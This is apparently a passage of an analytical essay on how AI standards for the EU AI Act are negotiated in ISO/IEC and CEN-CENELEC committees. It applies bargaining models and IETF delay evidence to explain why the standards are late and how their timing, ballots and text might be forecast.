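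A bargaining model of these talks would treat each national body as a party, but a body's capability depends on more than its vote. Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli argued in *The New Global Rulers* (2011) that a country has more influence in ISO and IEC if its standards system is centralised and well coordinated. Companies in such countries hear about proposals early and can agree on a common position before the international talks begin. The American system is split among many competing organisations, so American companies often hear later or disagree with one another in public. Büthe and Mattli were not studying AI, but their argument is a good reason not to base capability scores in SC 42 on the size of each country's AI industry.

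### From consensus to a ballot

Both systems aim for consensus, which doesn't have to be unanimous. The ISO/IEC directives (2026) define it as general agreement without "sustained opposition to substantial issues by any important part of the concerned interests". The committee's leaders decide whether an objection meets that description. They have to try in good faith to resolve it, but can go ahead if they fail. The veto rule, which fitted the autonomous weapons talks, therefore doesn't apply here.

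Once the leaders think there is consensus, the national bodies vote. The CEN-CENELEC (2026) rules differ from the international ones, and the two European organisations count votes differently. None of them counts abstentions.

| Organisation | First condition | Second condition |
|---|---|---|
| ISO and IEC | Two-thirds of the committee's participating members in favour | No more than a quarter of all votes against |
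| CEN | 55% of votes in favour | Countries in favour have at least 65% of the voting countries' population |
| CENELEC | More than half of votes in favour | At least 71% of weighted votes in favour |

Under the international rules, countries that took no part in the drafting can decide the result. Suppose 30 participating members vote 20 to 10 in favour of a draft. The draft meets the first condition but fails the second, because a third of the votes are against it. If 12 other countries also vote in favour, only 10 of the 42 votes (24 per cent) are against the draft, and it passes.

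Countries can also change their positions. The document format behind Microsoft Office, ISO/IEC 29500, failed a ballot in September 2007. The national bodies then met to address the comments and had 30 days to change their votes. Quality Digest reports that the format passed with 75 per cent of participating members in favour and 14 per cent of all votes against.

If the Commission has requested a standard, CEN and CENELEC count the votes twice, once for all members and once for those in the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). If the two results differ, the second stands. CEN-CENELEC (2023) explains that an EU law reserves these decisions for the EEA members. Under CEN's population rule, the German, French and Italian bodies could together block such a standard, whereas their governments would need a fourth country to block a law in the Council.

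### Two sponsors who won't give way

Suppose two companies propose different ways of testing AI systems, and a standards committee can adopt only one. Each company knows how good its own proposal is but not how good the other's is. *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2009) models this as a *war of attrition*, in which both companies hold out until one concedes. The model assumes that neither can pay the other to concede, partly because such payments could break antitrust law, and that no compromise is possible.

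A sponsor with a better proposal gains more from winning, so it holds out longer. The sponsor of the worse proposal concedes first, and the committee adopts the better one, but only after a delay.

To put numbers on this, let each proposal's quality *q* lie anywhere from 0 to 1 with equal probability. When one side concedes, the winner gets 3 times the quality of the winning proposal and the loser gets 2 times. Farrell and Simcoe define *vested interest*, *v*, as the difference between the two payoffs divided by the loser's payoff, here (3 − 2) ÷ 2 = 0.5. Let *r* be the rate at which waiting reduces the value of an agreement, here 0.25 a year. Their general solution then simplifies to:

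time until a sponsor concedes = (*v* ÷ *r*) × ln[1 ÷ (1 − *q*²)]

If Sponsor A's proposal has a quality of 0.6, A will hold out for 2 × ln(1 ÷ 0.64) ≈ 0.89 years, or about 11 months. Sponsor B, whose proposal has a quality of 0.8, would hold out for about two years. A therefore concedes after 11 months, when the delay has reduced the agreement's value by a fifth for both sponsors.

A concedes at that point because it no longer gains by waiting. B has held out for 11 months, so A can infer that B's quality is between 0.6 and 1, or 0.8 on average. A therefore expects to get 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 by conceding, and waiting another month would reduce the value of that by about 0.033. There is about a 5.6 per cent chance that B will concede during the month, and A would then gain 0.6 from winning instead of losing, so the expected benefit of waiting is also about 0.033.

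The next table shows what happens in this example as winning becomes more valuable. "Value" is the quality of the chosen proposal, reduced for the delay and averaged over all possible pairs of proposals.

| Winner's payoff ÷ loser's | *v* | A concedes after | Average delay | Value with holding out | Value of an immediate coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 11 months | 5 months | 0.59 | 0.50 |
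| 2 | 1 | 21 months | 11 months | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 2 | 43 months | 22 months | 0.46 | 0.50 |

Farrell and Simcoe find that it is often best to let the sponsors argue for a while and then have a neutral participant pick a winner at random. With *v* at 0.5, the best time to step in is after about seven months. If the winner gets three times as much as the loser, the committee would do better to toss a coin on the first day. A committee chair who rules that an objection isn't important enough to stop a draft plays a role similar to the neutral participant's.

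This model would be hard to use for forecasting, even if it were exactly right. With *v* at 0.5, the middle 80 per cent of delays range from two days to 15 months, because each delay's length depends on qualities that only the sponsors know. An outsider would also have to guess *v*.

The assumption that no compromise is possible fits some standards better than others. Negotiators cannot average two communication protocols, although Farrell and Simcoe mention a modem standard that ended a deadlock by including both. It should be easier to settle on a middle value for many high-risk AI requirements, such as how often a developer must retest a system, so the compromise model may work better for those.

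### Commercial stakes and slow internet standards

*Standard Setting Committees* (Simcoe 2010) models compromise by letting members keep improving their proposals and letting the sponsor of the best one offer the others concessions. Some delay is useful because the technology gets better. The delay becomes too long if winning brings large private benefits and concessions are an inefficient way to compensate the losers.

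He tested the model on the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's standards. His data covered 2,601 drafts submitted between 1993 and 2003, when the organisation was changing from a mostly academic group into a commercial one. To measure the commercial stakes, he calculated the private-sector share of email domains on each working group's mailing list, which he called the "suit-to-beard" ratio.

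Commercially important technology may also be more complicated, which could slow a committee down even without conflict. Simcoe therefore compared standards with documents that the IETF publishes without endorsing. Both go through the same review, but companies have little reason to fight over a document that nobody has to follow. A complex subject or a slow chair should delay both kinds of document.

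On average, standards took 774 days and the other documents took 595. Each extra percentage point of private-sector participation added 7.8 days to the time for standards, relative to the other documents. Private-sector participation rose by about 30 points over the period, so this estimate implies a delay of nearly eight months. The estimate was 5.4 days when Simcoe compared drafts within the same working group, and 12.3 days when he corrected for the possibility that authors had moved controversial drafts off the standards track.

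Simcoe's results are good evidence that commercial stakes slow committees down, but they wouldn't help much to forecast how long a particular standard will take. His main regression explained only 18 per cent of the variation in time. A group whose commercial share was one standard deviation (16 points) above average would take about four months longer than an average group, while the standard deviation of the times was about 19 months.

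### Why the European AI standards are late

The Commission requested standards for the AI Act in 2023. They were due by August 2025, but by April of that year CEN-CENELEC was saying they would be ready in 2026 (Euronews, 2025). In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC asked JTC 21 to set up a small drafting group to finish six of the most delayed drafts. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) gives the last quarter of 2026 as the new target. A standard on dataset quality went out for public comment in November 2025, three months after the finished standards were originally due. The delay was one reason the EU postponed the Act's duties for high-risk AI systems.

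Adam Leon Smith, who writes a newsletter on AI standards, lists several causes of the delay. The work was complex, the standards organisations had limited resources and the timetable was already tight. Parts of the EU AI Act had no equivalent in existing international work. The committee was also one of the largest and most diverse in memory, so building consensus took longer. Only this last cause has much to do with bargaining, and a large committee would need time to consult its members even if they all agreed.

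The timetable alone could explain why the committee missed the first deadline. The EU published the final Act in July 2024, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). Experts had started work before then, but they had only 13 months with the final text. Under the current rules, public comment takes 12 weeks and the final vote takes 8, which would have left about eight months for everything else. Even the documents that the IETF didn't endorse, which companies had little reason to fight over, took an average of 20 months.

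The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026) reports that European standards take six years on average to develop. The Commission had asked for the AI standards in about two years. A forecaster who knew that average could have predicted in 2023 that the AI standards would be late, without knowing anything about the companies' interests.

Conflict may still have added to the delay. If Simcoe's estimate applied to JTC 21, and the committee's commercial share were 30 percentage points higher than a typical committee's, the higher share would account for about eight of the 16 months between August 2025 and December 2026. But his estimate comes from internet protocols, and following them gives a company no legal protection.

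Farrell and Simcoe's war of attrition also assumes that both sponsors lose from delay, but a company that dislikes the AI Act's duties might gain from it. In the example, A is losing 0.4 a year by waiting when it concedes. If late standards saved A more than that in compliance costs, it would keep holding out. The conditional start that the Commission proposed in 2025 would have strengthened this incentive. The fixed dates weaken it, though late standards could still help companies argue for another postponement. None of the causes Smith lists involves deliberate stalling.

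The small drafting group is a test of these explanations. In a war of attrition, meeting more often doesn't help, because each sponsor is waiting for the other to give up. If the problem is workload, a few experienced people working full-time on a draft should speed it up. The law firm CMS reports that several committee members warned that the faster procedure could undermine consensus. If the six drafts now move quickly and attract few objections from national bodies, workload was probably the main cause, but if many national bodies then vote against them, the group has only postponed the conflict.

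A comparison group like Simcoe's would help too. Europe is also writing standards for the Cyber Resilience Act, a 2024 law on the security of digital products. It published the first on 18 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*. Companies have a lot at stake in both the AI and cybersecurity standards, but cybersecurity experts have older standards to build on. If the cybersecurity standards consistently took less time from request to publication, that would suggest novelty contributes more to delays than conflict does.

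For now, the tight timetable and the novelty of the work explain the missed deadline better than conflicting interests do. Conflict more plausibly explains why some drafts fell further behind than others, but outsiders can't check this without knowing what the committee was arguing about.

### Predicting the date, the vote and the text

Timing is the easiest of the three to forecast, at least roughly. Standards requested in 2023 would be finished in 2029 at the six-year average, or in 2027 at the four-year average that the Commission now wants. Under the rules, a draft that went out for comment in November 2025 and needed both voting periods could not have been finished before late March 2026, even with no time spent on revisions.

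The question also has to specify what counts as finished. After CEN and CENELEC publish a standard, the European Commission reviews it and decides whether to list it in the EU's Official Journal. Companies get the presumption of conformity only once the standard is listed. An accurate forecast of the publication date could therefore still mislead a company that needs legal certainty.

Whether a draft passes a ballot is usually a poor test of a model. Committee leaders normally put a draft to a vote only when they think it has enough support, so a forecaster who always predicted approval would probably do well. Predicting the number of negative votes would be a more informative test.

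Companies care most about a standard's text, which a bargaining model could in principle forecast. An analyst could put the possible retesting intervals on an issue scale and score each national body's position. But under CEN-CENELEC's rules, working documents should not leave the organisations involved in the work. AI Standards Hub notes that understanding the AI standards clearly used to require access to committee meetings or piecing together fragments from minutes. Simcoe could do his study because the IETF publishes its drafts and mailing lists. In November 2026, the EU's ombudswoman asked the Commission for more openness about how the AI standards are developed (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

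A naive baseline is to predict that the final standard will match the draft released for public comment. To improve on this, a model would have to forecast the changes made after the comments come in. Forecasting at the final vote would be too late, because by then the rules allow technical changes only in exceptional cases.

To test a model properly, researchers would need dated versions of each draft, the comments and votes of each national body, and the experts' employers. Interviews could fill some of the gaps. For *European AI Standards*, Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025) interviewed 23 organisations that develop AI, including Mistral and the defence company Helsing, about how they were dealing with the planned standards. Researchers could ask people inside JTC 21 for each national body's position and salience on a few disputed clauses, as earlier researchers did for EU laws, and keep the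 answers sealed until the standards are published.
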